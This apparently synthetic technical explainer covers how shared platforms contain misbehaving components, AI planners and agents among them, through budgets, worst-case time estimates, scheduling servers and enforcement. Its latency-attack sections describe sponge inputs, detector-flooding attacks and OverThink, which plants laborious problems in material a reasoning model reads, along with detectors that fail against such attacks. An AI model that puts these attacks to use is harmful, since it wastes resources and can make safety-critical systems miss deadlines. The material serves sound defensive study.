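# Containing misbehaving AI components with resource budgets and runtime enforcement

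## Shared platforms, budgets and enforcement

A car, a robot or a cloud server runs many programs side by side on one computer, and any of them can go wrong. Containment means limiting how far the damage spreads. The system caps the time and memory each program may use. It also checks what each program does while it runs and steps in when one breaks a limit or a rule, which is called runtime enforcement. Here, a component is a separately built piece of software that runs beside others, such as a control loop, a neural network or an agent (a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses and runs tool calls to finish a task). A shared platform is the hardware and system software whose processors, memory and devices serve several components.

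### Why components share a computer

Aircraft designers long gave each function its own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999), a report for the US aviation regulator and NASA, describes separate computers for autopilot, flight management and displays, usually with spare copies, so that a large transport plane could carry as many as 50 processors. A fault in one function tended to stay there, because the computers shared almost nothing. But all that hardware added weight, took up space, and had to be bought, powered, cooled and maintained, which was one reason to combine functions. Another reason was safety. The autothrottle managed engine thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, although a change in either disturbs the other, and Rushby blamed this artificial split for badly coordinated controls and confusing pilot interfaces.

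Cars are also moving from more than 100 small control units per vehicle to a few powerful central computers, which saves wiring and weight, according to *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) reports that even a single control unit now typically holds tens to hundreds of software components. AI adds to the pressure to consolidate, because computer vision for driver assistance needs more computing power than the older embedded controllers have. One design in the review by Mauser and colleagues uses a real-time operating system to drive the actuators and Linux to run object detection.

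Data centres share machines between workloads to increase utilisation. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on 144 software-engineering tasks and found that an agent kept a single processor core busy only 13.2% of the time on average with one language model and 7.6% with another, so a machine reserved for one such agent would be idle most of the time.

### What one component can do to another

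A misbehaving component can harm others through the resources they share. In the simplest case, it holds the processor, for example in an endless loop, while everything else waits. It can also use up shared memory. Zheng and colleagues saw an agent's memory use change by up to 2.9 GB within one second, and on a crowded host an increase of that size can leave no memory for anything else.

Components can also interfere with each other on the connections between processor and memory, even when each has its own processor core. *AXI-REALM* (2025), which presents a hardware design for regulating this traffic, identifies interference at the chip's shared buses and interconnects as a major source of unpredictable timing. Benz (2026), in *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, describes the form most relevant to AI, in which specialised accelerators move large blocks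 of data on their own and slow down time-critical programs while doing so.

A faulty component can also corrupt another component's memory. Rushby attributed the loss of the Phobos I spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. He pointed out that the function causing such a fault can keep running normally.

Finally, a component can stay within its resource budget and still do damage through its actions. A planner needs no extra processor time to command a robot arm to move too fast. Actions that are harmless individually can also be excessive in number. For example, one agent in the measurements by Zheng and colleagues ran the same test command 56 times in a row. Caps on time and memory protect poorly against these problems, so platforms also need limits on the number of actions and rules about their content.

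### Isolation, and the cost of doing without it

Spatial and temporal isolation together prevent components from interfering with each other. Spatial isolation means that software in one component cannot change another's code or private data, or command its private devices. Temporal isolation means that one component's timing cannot make another miss its deadlines. Rushby defined temporal isolation more strictly, to cover the rate, delay and regularity of access to every shared resource. He also proposed a "Gold Standard" for both properties, under which a shared system should contain faults as effectively as an ideal system in which each component has its own processor and communication lines. The standard does not cover failure of the shared processor itself, which only duplicate hardware helps against.

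The isolation a system needs depends on the criticality of its components, meaning the level of assurance against failure that each one requires. Safety standards divide criticality into levels. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has four safety integrity levels, from A to D (the strictest), plus a class for software with no safety requirement. Higher levels require more analysis, testing and documentation, so they cost more.

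Without isolation, a bug in the least important component can bring down the most important one, and nobody can vouch for the braking software without also vouching for the music player. ISO 26262 leaves developers two options, according to an overview of functional safety measures by AUTOSAR (2023), the partnership that standardises automotive software. They can build all the software to the highest level present, or they can show that the lower-level components cannot interfere with the higher-level ones. Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of research on platforms that host several criticality levels, warn that the first option could increase development costs massively. It can also make a system less safe. Rushby observed that designers tend to leave out useful extras such as continuous self-tests when everything in an autopilot must meet the top aviation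 level. For a robot with a neural-network planner, developers who chose the first option would need to provide the same evidence for the network as for the motor controller.

There is some disagreement about whether to isolate components of equal criticality from each other. AUTOSAR notes that ISO 26262 does not require it. Rushby thought it advisable anyway, because sharing creates paths for faults that nobody considered when assessing the functions one at a time. His argument seems stronger the more components share a machine.

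Isolation is also harder on some platforms than on others. AUTOSAR's older Classic platform, designed for small microcontrollers, has well-established isolation mechanisms. The newer Adaptive platform runs on the high-performance processors that driver assistance needs, and *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) still finds significant difficulties with memory, timing and execution there.

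### Budgets and worst-case times

A budget is the amount of a resource, or the number of actions, that a component may use in a stated period or task. An overrun is an attempt to use more. The natural starting point for a processor-time budget is the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that caches, pipelines and branch prediction make processors fast on average but make an upper bound on execution time hard to establish.

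On deterministic hardware, each task has one true WCET, but Burns and Davis stress that engineers can rarely know it with certainty. They have to estimate it, and more cautious methods give larger estimates. In 2007 Steve Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, made the founding observation of mixed-criticality research, that the more critical a task is, the more conservatively engineers estimate its WCET and the larger the estimate. The same code can therefore have two estimates, an ordinary one that testing supports and a larger one that a certifier would accept.

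### A robot with three tasks

The example used here and in later sections has one processor and three tasks. Each task becomes ready once per period and must finish before its next period begins, so its deadline equals its period.

| Task | Criticality | Period | Budget | Conservative estimate | Share of processor at budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | High | 10 ms | 2 ms | 3 ms | 20% |
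| AI planner | Low | 20 ms | 9 ms | none | 45% |
| Collision check | High | 50 ms | 8 ms | 16 ms | 16% |

At their budgets the tasks need 81% of the processor, so the robot can normally run all of them. If both critical tasks took as long as their conservative estimates allow, they would need 62% between them, and the planner would bring the total to 107%. The robot therefore cannot be guaranteed to run every task in the worst case a certifier might consider.

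Suppose the designers follow a common rule and give tasks with shorter periods higher priority, so that motor control comes first, the planner second and the collision check last. If the low-criticality planner gets stuck in a loop, motor control still gets its 2 ms out of every 10, but the planner uses the other 8. The collision check, a safety function, then never runs, even though the planner hasn't touched its memory.

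Ranking the tasks by criticality instead would make the planner miss a deadline in normal operation, even though the processor is idle 19% of the time. If all three tasks become ready at once, motor control runs for 2 ms, the collision check for 8 ms, and motor control for another 2 ms. That leaves the planner 8 ms before its deadline at 20 ms, but it needs 9 ms. Capping the planner's time works better. With the original priorities and the planner limited to 9 ms in every 20 ms, the collision check finishes within 34 ms, as long as the two critical tasks keep to their own budgets.

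### From declaration to recovery

Implementations in this field vary considerably, but nearly all follow the same five steps: declare a budget, check that all the budgets fit, measure use, intervene, and recover.

The developer first declares what the component needs. The system then checks whether it can meet this demand alongside those it has already accepted (admission control). Rajkumar, Juvva and colleagues (2001), in *End-to-End Reservation Services in Real-Time Mach*, built both steps into an operating-system kernel using reservations, which guarantee a component a fixed amount of processor time in every period and can also limit it to that amount. On a 120 MHz Pentium, the admission check took 25 microseconds with one reservation and 195 with twenty, and the kernel ran it only when a thread asked for a new reservation or a larger one. The check therefore need not add much overhead,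 but its accuracy depends on the numbers the developer declares.

Next, the system measures use while the component runs. To protect timing, the AUTOSAR operating system tracks three causes of lateness: how long a task executes, how long it locks shared resources or disables interrupts, and how soon it starts again after its last activation. It doesn't rely on missed deadlines for this, because a task may miss its deadline when a different task overruns. In the robot, an overrun by the planner would make the collision check late.

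When the measured use reaches the limit, the system intervenes. Rajkumar and colleagues tested this with threads in infinite loops. A thread with a strict reservation of 10% of the processor got 10%, although many other threads were competing for it. Its share changed to match when they raised the reservation to 15% and then cut it to 5%.

Recovery is the last step, and designers easily neglect it. The system needs a way to restore the component or determine that it should stay off. AUTOSAR describes increasingly severe responses, from a message that lets the component handle its own error, through shutdown or restart of its partition (the protected memory area in which it runs), to a reset of the whole controller. These responses are coarse, since a partition may hold many components and a restart forced by one also takes down all the healthy ones.

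### Refuse, throttle, degrade, replace, terminate

Interventions differ in what they leave running. The mildest is refusal, where the system rejects a new component because the budgets would no longer fit, or blocks a single forbidden memory access or command, and everything else keeps running. Throttling slows or pauses a component without ending it. For example, the robot's planner waits for its next period once it has used its 9 ms. Linux control groups, which count and limit the resources of a group of processes, can slow an agent's processes when their memory use passes a soft threshold, or freeze them entirely.

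Degrading means accepting less work or lower-quality results. The planner might run every 40 ms instead of every 20, which would cut its share of the processor from 45% to 22.5%, or it might switch to a smaller network. The whole system can also degrade through a mode change, dropping or reducing less critical tasks so that the critical ones can use as much time as their conservative estimates allow. In the robot, motor control and the collision check would then get 62% of the processor, and the planner would get whatever is left.

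When a component is on time but its output is no longer safe to follow, the system can substitute a stored value or hand over to a fallback controller, a simple, verified component that might only stop the robot. Terminating a job, process or agent before it finishes is certain to free its resources, but it loses the most work. It also requires that nothing critical depends on the unfinished result. For example, a robot that terminates its planner in the middle of a movement still needs another source of commands for the arm.

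### Milliseconds and minutes

Which of these disrupts the system least depends on the kind of AI component, and two kinds come up often. One is a neural network inside a control system, like the robot's planner. It must produce an output every few milliseconds, and a late output is usually worthless because newer sensor data has already replaced its input. Pausing such a network for long therefore amounts to switching it off, and the system needs a substitute ready within the same cycle. But abandoning one late computation does little harm, because a fresh one starts almost at once. The output is typically a handful of numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, so a simple program can check it against fixed limits.

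The other kind is an agent in a container, a package that gives a program its own files and a restricted view of the host machine. The tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured took 5 to 11 minutes. The language model's reasoning accounted for 40–45% of that time, and tool calls and start-up for the rest. Throttling that delays such a task by a few seconds does no harm. The scarce resource here is memory. Agents needed 2–4 GB at their peaks, so a host with 128 GB could guarantee room for only 32 to 64 of them, which would leave more than 60% of its processing capacity free. An agent's outputs are shell commands, file edits and program runs, which a table of upper and lower limits cannot screen.

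Short cloud functions and agents differ most in what happens when the system kills them. A cloud function can run again, but an agent's progress is stored in the accumulated context of its conversation with the model. Zheng and colleagues note that the agent loses all of that context when the kernel kills its container for exceeding the memory limit. A burst of memory use lasting a second or two can therefore destroy ten minutes of work.

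## Why AI components overrun and how budgets are sized

The robot's planner has a budget of 9 ms in every 20 ms, and the guarantee for the collision check depends on that figure. A budget is fairly easy to choose for a motor controller, which does nearly the same arithmetic every cycle, but harder for a neural network, whose running time can depend on the camera image or a user's request. An attacker may be able to choose those inputs.

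### What makes running times vary

Part of a network's work is nearly constant, because an image of fixed size usually passes through the same layers and multiplications whatever it shows. Even so, *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) found large variation in the running times of eleven models and algorithms from a driving system. LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings, took 82 ms on average, but its fastest and slowest runs were 282 ms apart. A network that labels every pixel by type took 149 ms on average and varied by only 19 ms.

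Some of this variation arises because the amount of work depends on the image. Faster R-CNN, one of the object detectors in the tests, first proposes regions that might contain objects and then examines each one, so its running time differed between city, residential and road scenes. YOLOv3 makes all its predictions in a single pass, and the scene had little effect on its running time.

Many detectors also end with a step called non-maximum suppression, which compares overlapping candidate boxes and discards duplicates. In common implementations, its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. A tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, then has to match every detection against every object it is already following. False detections add especially heavy work because the tracker keeps them for a while, which means more matching in later frames.

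Other networks vary in running time because their designers wanted to save work on easy inputs. A network with early exits stops at an intermediate layer once its confidence in the answer is high enough. This lowers the average running time, but a hard image still goes through every layer, so the average is a poor guide to how large the budget must be.

Running time varies much more for language models. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer outputs take longer. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide these from the user. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) counted the reasoning tokens that three models spent on different kinds of problem. Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers therefore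 can't set a budget by judging how hard a task looks to a person.

Caches and competition for memory or accelerators make execution time vary even when the number of operations is fixed. With agents, bursts of memory use and retry loops also increase the resources a task uses.

### Inputs designed to be slow

A latency attack uses an input that makes a model do far more work than usual. Some of these attacks leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss them. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2021) introduced the idea. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) reports that sponge examples often raised the time and energy use of language models about 30-fold, and that an attack on a cloud translation service raised its response time from 1 ms to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was smaller. A later study found at most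 about 3% more energy use in the image classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results.

Later attacks targeted object detectors. The attack in *Overload* (2023) created many false candidate boxes to slow down non-maximum suppression, which increased the processing time for a single image up to tenfold. But flooding a detector with false candidates also tends to make it miss real objects. Groundswell, one attack in the survey, raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total processing time from 15.2 ms to 41.4 ms. The detector then found only 18% of the objects it had found before. At a weaker setting it still found 64%, but processing took 24.0 ms, within the researchers' 30 ms limit.

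There is also good reason to doubt that these attacks work well outside the laboratory. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four of them on 15 versions of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not carry over from one version or model size to another, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a vehicle runs. The detectors also limit how many candidates they pass on (25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in YOLOv8). Monteuuis and colleagues calculated that, with non-maximum suppression running on a graphics processor, no attack within those limits could use up a time budget of 100 to 500 ms. On an ordinary processor, however, YOLOv5's higher limit allowed a delay of 2 seconds.

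Whether an attack causes a missed deadline also depends on how much of the total time the attacked stage takes. Suppose a sequence of stages normally takes time *T* and has a deadline *D*, and the attacked stage accounts for a fraction *f* of *T*. The survey shows that the system misses its deadline only if the attack slows that stage by a factor *A* greater than

1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

The slowdown of a single stage can be misleading because it can be much larger than the slowdown of the whole pipeline. If a detector and tracker together take 20 ms and the tracker accounts for 10% of that time, an attacker would have to slow the tracker more than 7.5 times to miss a 33 ms deadline. The SlowTrack attack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28, which was still enough to crash the simulated vehicle in about 95% of runs.

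Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested whether this makes them safe, using driving videos and an embedded board with a deadline of 33 ms per frame (30 frames a second). They assumed a strong attacker who knows the model and can alter the pixels between the camera and the detector. Adding one fixed, faint pattern to every frame left the detector's running time unchanged but produced false detections that slowed the tracker behind it. With ByteTrack, a common tracker, total processing time rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, depending on the detector, and the system missed no deadlines. With a pattern four times as strong, the worst combination became 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline.

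The same measurements show that a poor choice of components can do more harm than a weak attack. One combination of detector and tracker missed 70% of its deadlines under the faintest pattern, even though that pattern slowed it by only about 1%.

### Defences against slow inputs

One defence is to train the detector on attacked images so that it produces fewer false boxes. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) did this and, according to the survey, raised the speed of an attacked detector from 13 to 43 frames a second on an embedded board. Another defence is to clean up the image first, for example by compressing it. This removed most of the false boxes in tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, but they didn't try attacks designed to survive the cleaning. In a separate experiment on a system that sends uncertain images to a cloud model, attackers who knew about the cleaning defeated all twelve methods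 tested.

A cap on work can limit an attack without detecting it, but it has to come before the expensive step. Monteuuis and colleagues cut the maximum number of detections from 300 to 10, which reduced the detector's output under attack to between 6 and 8 boxes. The software applies that cap after non-maximum suppression, so it protects the tracker but not the suppression step. A defence called TrackShield limits how many detections and known objects enter the tracker's matching step. Against SlowTrack, these limits alone cut the average tracking time from 140 ms to 12.6 ms. Also removing likely false objects cut it to 6.3 ms, although tracking accuracy did not recover.

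Caps also discard detections of real objects. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, limiting one detector to 10 detections per frame almost eliminated the slowdown, but kept only 42% of the detections in unattacked images. That seems a poor trade for a car in traffic, particularly since the attack had slowed this detector and its tracker by only 8%.

### Slowing down a reasoning model

An attacker can add more work to a reasoning model's task because the length of its reasoning has no natural limit. In the OverThink attack, Kumar and colleagues placed an irrelevant but laborious problem in material the model would read, such as a web page or a code repository. The model still answered the user's question correctly, but it also worked on the planted problem in its hidden reasoning, where the user was unlikely to see it.

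On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages of text, the attack increased reasoning tokens up to 46-fold. Images with embedded problems had a weaker effect, up to 2.7-fold. For coding agents, the paper reports the largest increase as 17-fold in one place and 12.7-fold in another. These figures count tokens, and the delay a user notices also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

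The existing defences that Kumar and colleagues tested were mostly ineffective or made the model worse at its task. Detection has also done badly against other attacks of this type. ReasoningBomb made models produce six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions did, and evaded the tested detectors in more than 98% of cases. Asking the model to be brief may shorten its output on average, but only a limit enforced by the surrounding software can guarantee a maximum length. Such a limit also cuts off answers to legitimate questions when they need to be longer.

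### Three ways to estimate the worst case

Static analysis derives an upper bound on a program's running time from its code and a model of the processor, without running the program. It needs a maximum number of iterations for every loop. In a fixed network, the known layer sizes determine these maximums. The loops in non-maximum suppression have a maximum only if the number of candidates is capped, and a language model's generation loop has one only if the output length is capped.

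The resulting bound can be far above normal use. In one study that the survey cites, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, much longer than a typical translation. Static analysis also requires detailed hardware timing information that makers of AI accelerators often don't publish.

A simpler approach is to run the component many times, take the longest time and add a margin. LaneNet's longest run in the tests by Liu and colleagues took 340 ms, so a 20% margin, for example, would give a budget of 408 ms. Engineers choose the margin by judgement, and the method provides no estimate of how likely an overrun is.

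Probabilistic WCET analysis replaces the single figure with an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that one run will take longer than any given budget. Designers choose an acceptable probability and read the budget off the curve. However, the overruns they are interested in are usually too rare to measure. If a network runs 30 times a second, observing a single one-in-a-billion overrun would take more than a year of recording on average.

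Analysts therefore use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to extend the curve beyond the data. They take the longest run from each block of measurements, or all the runs above a high threshold, and fit a standard distribution to them. In a simple case the curve falls exponentially. If a fraction *p*₀ of runs exceed a budget *x*₀, then the budget *x* for a smaller probability *p* is

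*x* = *x*₀ + *β* ln(*p*₀/*p*)

where *β* is a time, estimated from the measurements, that shows how slowly the curve falls. Making overruns ten times rarer then always costs the same extra time, about 2.3*β*.

### False interventions and idle capacity

A hypothetical network runs 30 times a second and takes an average of 12 ms per run. One run in 100 takes longer than 18 ms, and *β* is 1 ms.

| Chance of overrun per run | Budget | Average time between overruns | Budget unused on average |
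|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18.0 ms | 3.3 seconds | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22.6 ms | 5.6 minutes | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 27.2 ms | 9.3 hours | 56% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 34.1 ms | 386 days | 65% |

The network would exceed a 99th-percentile budget every 3.3 seconds. Most of these overruns would be harmless. On this curve, half of the runs that exceed 18 ms would finish within another 0.7 ms, so a system that stops them at the limit would discard many good results that were almost ready. The one-in-a-million budget nearly eliminates such false interventions but requires 9.2 ms more in every frame. The one-in-a-billion budget is longer than the 33.3 ms between frames, so it wouldn't fit even on a processor that ran nothing else.

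Other programs can use the time that the network leaves over, but the admission check can't promise it to them because it must treat the whole budget as taken. The loss can be large. LaneNet finished within 160 ms in more than 95% of runs, so a budget of 340 ms would leave at least 180 ms unused nearly every time. With a budget of 160 ms, up to one run in 20 could overrun.

Whether an overrun counts as rare also depends on how many copies are running. With a one-in-a-million budget, a single car would have an overrun about every 9.3 hours of driving, but a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one every 33 seconds.

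### When the estimates stop holding

The times in the table hold only if runs are independent, and camera frames aren't. If 1% of runs overran independently, three overruns in a row would start about once every 9.3 hours, and a designer might reasonably decide that the robot can cope with that. But a crowded junction that slows down one frame will probably slow down the next fifty. Overruns could still average 1% of runs, but they would come in long bursts, which are much more dangerous for a control system than isolated misses. Statistical methods can allow for some dependence between runs if the measurements contain it.

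The measurements also have to resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. A budget based on recordings of quiet roads may not suit a city centre, and one measured on an otherwise idle accelerator may be too small once other programs share it. A software update or a retrained model can shift the whole distribution of execution times. A budget based on the largest observed time also depends on the measurement conditions, even though it has no probability attached.

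An attacker invalidates the estimate more thoroughly, because the curve describes how often slow inputs occur by chance, not how often someone can find and reuse them. A fixed pattern like the one in *TrackFlood* affects every frame, so an overrun that was one in a million in testing could become continuous. Static bounds still hold under attack if the caps they rely on are enforced and the hardware model is correct. For a component that reads untrusted input, it therefore seems safer to cap the work first and use probabilities only for the remaining variation.

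### Dividing time between several tasks

A good estimate of one task's running time isn't enough to set its budget, because the other tasks need time too. In the robot, the planner's budget could rise from 9 ms to 12 ms if the critical tasks stay within their budgets. Above 12 ms, the collision check could miss its deadline. If measurements suggest that the planner needs 14 ms, the designers have to accept more overruns or free up time elsewhere.

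*Execution time budget assignment for mixed criticality systems* (Khelassi and Abdeddaïm, 2024) proposes a way to decide which tasks should give up time. Each critical task gets its longest known running time as a budget. Each of the other tasks has a list of possible budgets, from its longest known running time down to its median. The method aims to choose budgets that fit all the tasks in and maximize the probability that all the less critical tasks stay within their budgets.

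One method starts by setting every task's budget to its longest running time. If the tasks don't all fit, it picks, from the less critical tasks, the one whose typical running time is furthest below its maximum, and lowers that task's budget step by step. If the tasks still don't fit, it moves on to the next one. The idea is that a task that rarely needs its maximum loses least from a cut.

In the worked example, two less critical tasks and one critical task each take up to 3 units of time, with periods of 6, 9 and 12 units. Together they need 108% of the processor. The method cuts the second task's budget from 3 units to 1, so all three fit. But the second task finishes within 1 unit only 40% of the time, so the system would stop it in 60% of its runs. This is the best solution available, but a bad one if anybody depends on that task. A designer might do better to buy a faster processor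 or run the task less often.

Khelassi and Abdeddaïm also tested the method on six ordinary benchmark programs. The probability that all six would stay within budget was 0.03 with median budgets and 0.41 or 0.42 with their method, depending on how they measured variability. The best possible assignment reached 0.83. Their method is much faster than an exact search when there are many tasks, but six tasks with nine possible budgets each give only about 530,000 combinations, which designers can search before deployment. For a system this small, the exact search looks like the better choice.

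Over ten minutes of running the programs, the share of runs that finished within budget was close to the prediction, for example 75% measured against 72% predicted. The programs' inputs never changed, however, and inputs are a major source of variation in neural networks. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent. A crowded street slows a detector and its tracker together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong result.

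### Adjusting budgets while the system runs

Fixed budgets can't adjust when a vehicle moves from a quiet road to a busy one. In *Enhancing Adaptive Mixed-Criticality Scheduling with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mendes, Souto and Diniz (2024) trained a small neural network to move execution time between tasks during operation. They built on a protocol that drops less critical work when a critical task exceeds its ordinary budget.

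The network takes each task's current budget and latest running time as input. It raises one task's budget by 10% and lowers two others by 5% each. During training, it received a small reward whenever a job started and a penalty for every overrun, which was doubled for critical tasks. It runs at the lowest priority, when the processor would otherwise be idle, and needs about 1.2 ms per decision on a Raspberry Pi 4.

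A simple arithmetic check rejects any change that could make a critical task miss its deadline. The check is stricter than necessary, so it also rejects some safe changes. But because of it, the safety of the critical tasks doesn't depend on what the network has learned, which is probably the most useful part of the design.

Mendes and colleagues tested this in simulation on 200 sets of tasks modelled on car software, half with 150 small functions and half with 250. The number of cancelled jobs fell by a median factor of about 1,100 for the smaller sets and 450 for the larger ones. In the worst case it fell by a factor of only 1.5, a reduction of one third, which is less than the minimum of 50% that they claim.

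These results are hard to apply to a real system. To get enough overruns to study, Mendes and colleagues set the initial budgets between the 50th and 80th percentiles, so that 20% to 50% of runs would exceed them. They also trained nine versions of the network for each set of tasks and reported the best. With realistic budgets, the network would have very few overruns to learn from. Training lasted 100 simulated seconds, in which a task that runs every 10 ms completes 10,000 jobs. If one job in a million overran, that training would probably contain no overruns. Mendes and colleagues leave open whether training is feasible under those conditions.

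The simulations didn't include attacks. A network that responds to recent running times might give more time to a component that an attacker has slowed down, taking that time from healthy components of low criticality. The deadline check would still protect the critical tasks.

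## Limiting processor time

The operating system enforces a processor-time budget by stopping a component that has used up its share and letting it continue later. Several mechanisms do this, and they differ mainly in how much processor time they leave idle and how long a component may have to wait for its turn.

### Fixed time windows

The simplest mechanism is a timetable. ARINC 653, an avionics standard for running several functions on one computer, uses a repeating cycle called the major frame. Designers divide the frame into windows and assign each window to a component or a group of components. When a window ends, a timer interrupt stops whatever is running, and the next window begins. The robot could use a frame of 20 ms:

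| Window | Component |
|---|---|
| 0–2 ms | Motor control |
| 2–10 ms | AI planner |
| 10–12 ms | Motor control |
| 12–13 ms | AI planner |
| 13–17 ms | Collision check |
| 17–20 ms | Spare |

The collision check needs 8 ms and gets 4 ms per frame, so it finishes within 40 ms even if it becomes ready just after its window has closed. A planner stuck in a loop can't delay it past that limit. Admission control is also easy, because the system only has to check that the windows fit into the frame.

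The drawback is that no other component can use the time one leaves over. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) includes a worked example for Xen, a hypervisor (software that lets several operating systems share one computer), with an ARINC 653 scheduler. The processor is idle for 4 ms out of 20, although other components have work waiting the whole time. One component receives an input just as its window closes and has to wait 8 ms for its next window.

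The loss would be larger for a neural network with a cautious budget. The one in the previous section left 56% of its budget unused on average, and fixed windows would waste all of that time.

### A core for one component

On a multicore computer, designers can permanently assign one core to one component. No scheduler then has to divide that core's time, and a component stuck in an endless loop delays only itself. The hypervisor Bao always works this way, and the hypervisors Xen and ACRN offer it as an option. Here too, other components cannot use the idle time. If a two-core version of the robot gave the planner its own core, that core would be idle 55% of the time.

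*Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how isolating a robot arm's control loop, which runs 1,000 times a second, affects its timing. The team first ran the loop alongside perception software on a board with four ARM cores, then replayed the same workload with the loop in its own partition. With the partition, the standard deviation of the cycle time fell from 12.58 to 1.95 microseconds, and the largest deviation fell from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds. The share of cycles off by more than 50 microseconds fell from 2% to zero.

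The partition had its own memory and devices as well as its own cores, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the cores. It also covered only one workload. The control loop missed no cycles in either setup, so the benefit was steadier timing, which matters most when several motors have to move together. Components on separate cores can still slow each other down through shared caches and memory, which need their own limits.

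### How one long job delays the others

The robot's three tasks share a single core, with priorities in the order motor control, planner, collision check. The worst-case response time *R* of a task is the longest time it can take from becoming ready to finishing. With fixed priorities it satisfies

*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R*/*T*ⱼ⌉ *C*ⱼ

where *C* is the task's own execution time and the sum covers all higher-priority tasks *j*, with execution times *C*ⱼ and periods *T*ⱼ. The brackets round up to a whole number of jobs (single runs of a task). Because *R* is on both sides, engineers start with a small value and recalculate until the result stops changing. For the collision check it settles at 34 ms:

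8 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 9 = 34

Now suppose that one planner job needs 30 ms instead of 9, perhaps because the camera image is unusually crowded. That adds 21 ms of work, but the collision check's worst response time rises by 60 ms:

8 + 10 × 2 + 5 × 9 + 21 = 94

The increase is so large because new motor-control and planner jobs keep becoming ready while the collision check waits, and they all run before it. The planner job that caused the delay ends after only 38 ms, but the check still misses its 50 ms deadline. The next check becomes ready at 50 ms and finishes at 115 ms, so it misses its deadline too.

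### Sporadic servers

In scheduling, a server is a mechanism that gives a component a budget *Q* of processor time for every period *P* and decides when the component may run. Servers differ mainly in how they refill the budget, and a poorly chosen refill rule can weaken the guarantee.

A deferrable server refills a component's whole budget at fixed times, for example every 20 ms. The component can save its budget until just before a refill and then use two budgets in a row. In the robot, the planner could take 18 ms of processor time, interrupted only by motor control. The collision check's worst response time would then rise from 34 to 45 ms, which still meets the deadline but leaves much less room.

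A sporadic server prevents this by returning each piece of budget one full period after the component began to use it. If the planner starts using its 9 ms late, it also gets them back late. The planner therefore never interferes with the other tasks more than an ordinary task that needs 9 ms every 20 ms would. With this server, the collision check's response time stays at 34 ms when the planner job needs 30 ms.

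Now the planner is delayed instead. Its job needs 30 ms of processor time, which the server supplies over four 20 ms periods (9 + 9 + 9 + 3 ms), so the job ends at most 80 ms after it becomes ready. If all three tasks become ready together, it ends after 65 ms.

The server doesn't help the planner catch up. By the time the long job ends, three newer planner jobs are waiting. If every job needs its full 9 ms, the planner has no budget left to clear the backlog and stays behind indefinitely. It would do better to discard the waiting jobs and start again with the newest camera image.

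The 34 ms also depend on motor control using no more than its 2 ms. Designers could give motor control a server too, but stopping it halfway through a calculation may be worse than letting it run. For critical tasks, they often prefer to take time from less critical ones, which requires a mode change.

### Constant bandwidth servers

Fixed-priority scheduling can't always use the whole processor. Even with the robot's planner at its limit of 12 ms, the processor is idle 4% of the time. Earliest-deadline-first scheduling (EDF) avoids this loss by always running the ready task whose deadline comes soonest. But under EDF, a task that overruns can make any other task late.

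Luca Abeni and Giorgio Buttazzo introduced the constant bandwidth server in 1998 to combine EDF with isolation. The server keeps each task within its share of the processor, however much time the task requests. Abeni and Buttazzo had in mind multimedia programs, whose running times vary a lot, like those of neural networks. *Resource Reservation in Dynamic Real-Time Systems* (Abeni, 2004) describes a system that reserves time for critical tasks based on their worst-case running time and for multimedia tasks based on their average.

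The server has a budget *Q* and a period *P*, and keeps track of two values, the remaining budget *q* and a current deadline *d*. Casini, Abeni and colleagues (2017), in *Constant Bandwidth Servers with Constrained Deadlines*, set out the rules for the "hard" version, which enforces the budget as a strict cap:

- **Arrival.** When work arrives at an idle server at time *t*, the server keeps *q* and *d* if *q*/(*d* − *t*) is less than *Q*/*P*. Otherwise, or if the deadline has passed, it sets *q* = *Q* and *d* = *t* + *P*.
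- **Exhaustion.** While the component runs, *q* falls by the time it uses. When *q* reaches zero, the component has to stop and wait until time *d*.
- **Replenishment.** At time *d*, the server sets *q* = *Q* and moves the deadline back by *P*.

In the original version, the server refilled the budget as soon as it ran out and only postponed the deadline. An overrunning component could then continue whenever no task with an earlier deadline needed the processor. This wastes less processor time, but the budget then guarantees a minimum and no longer limits how much the component can use.

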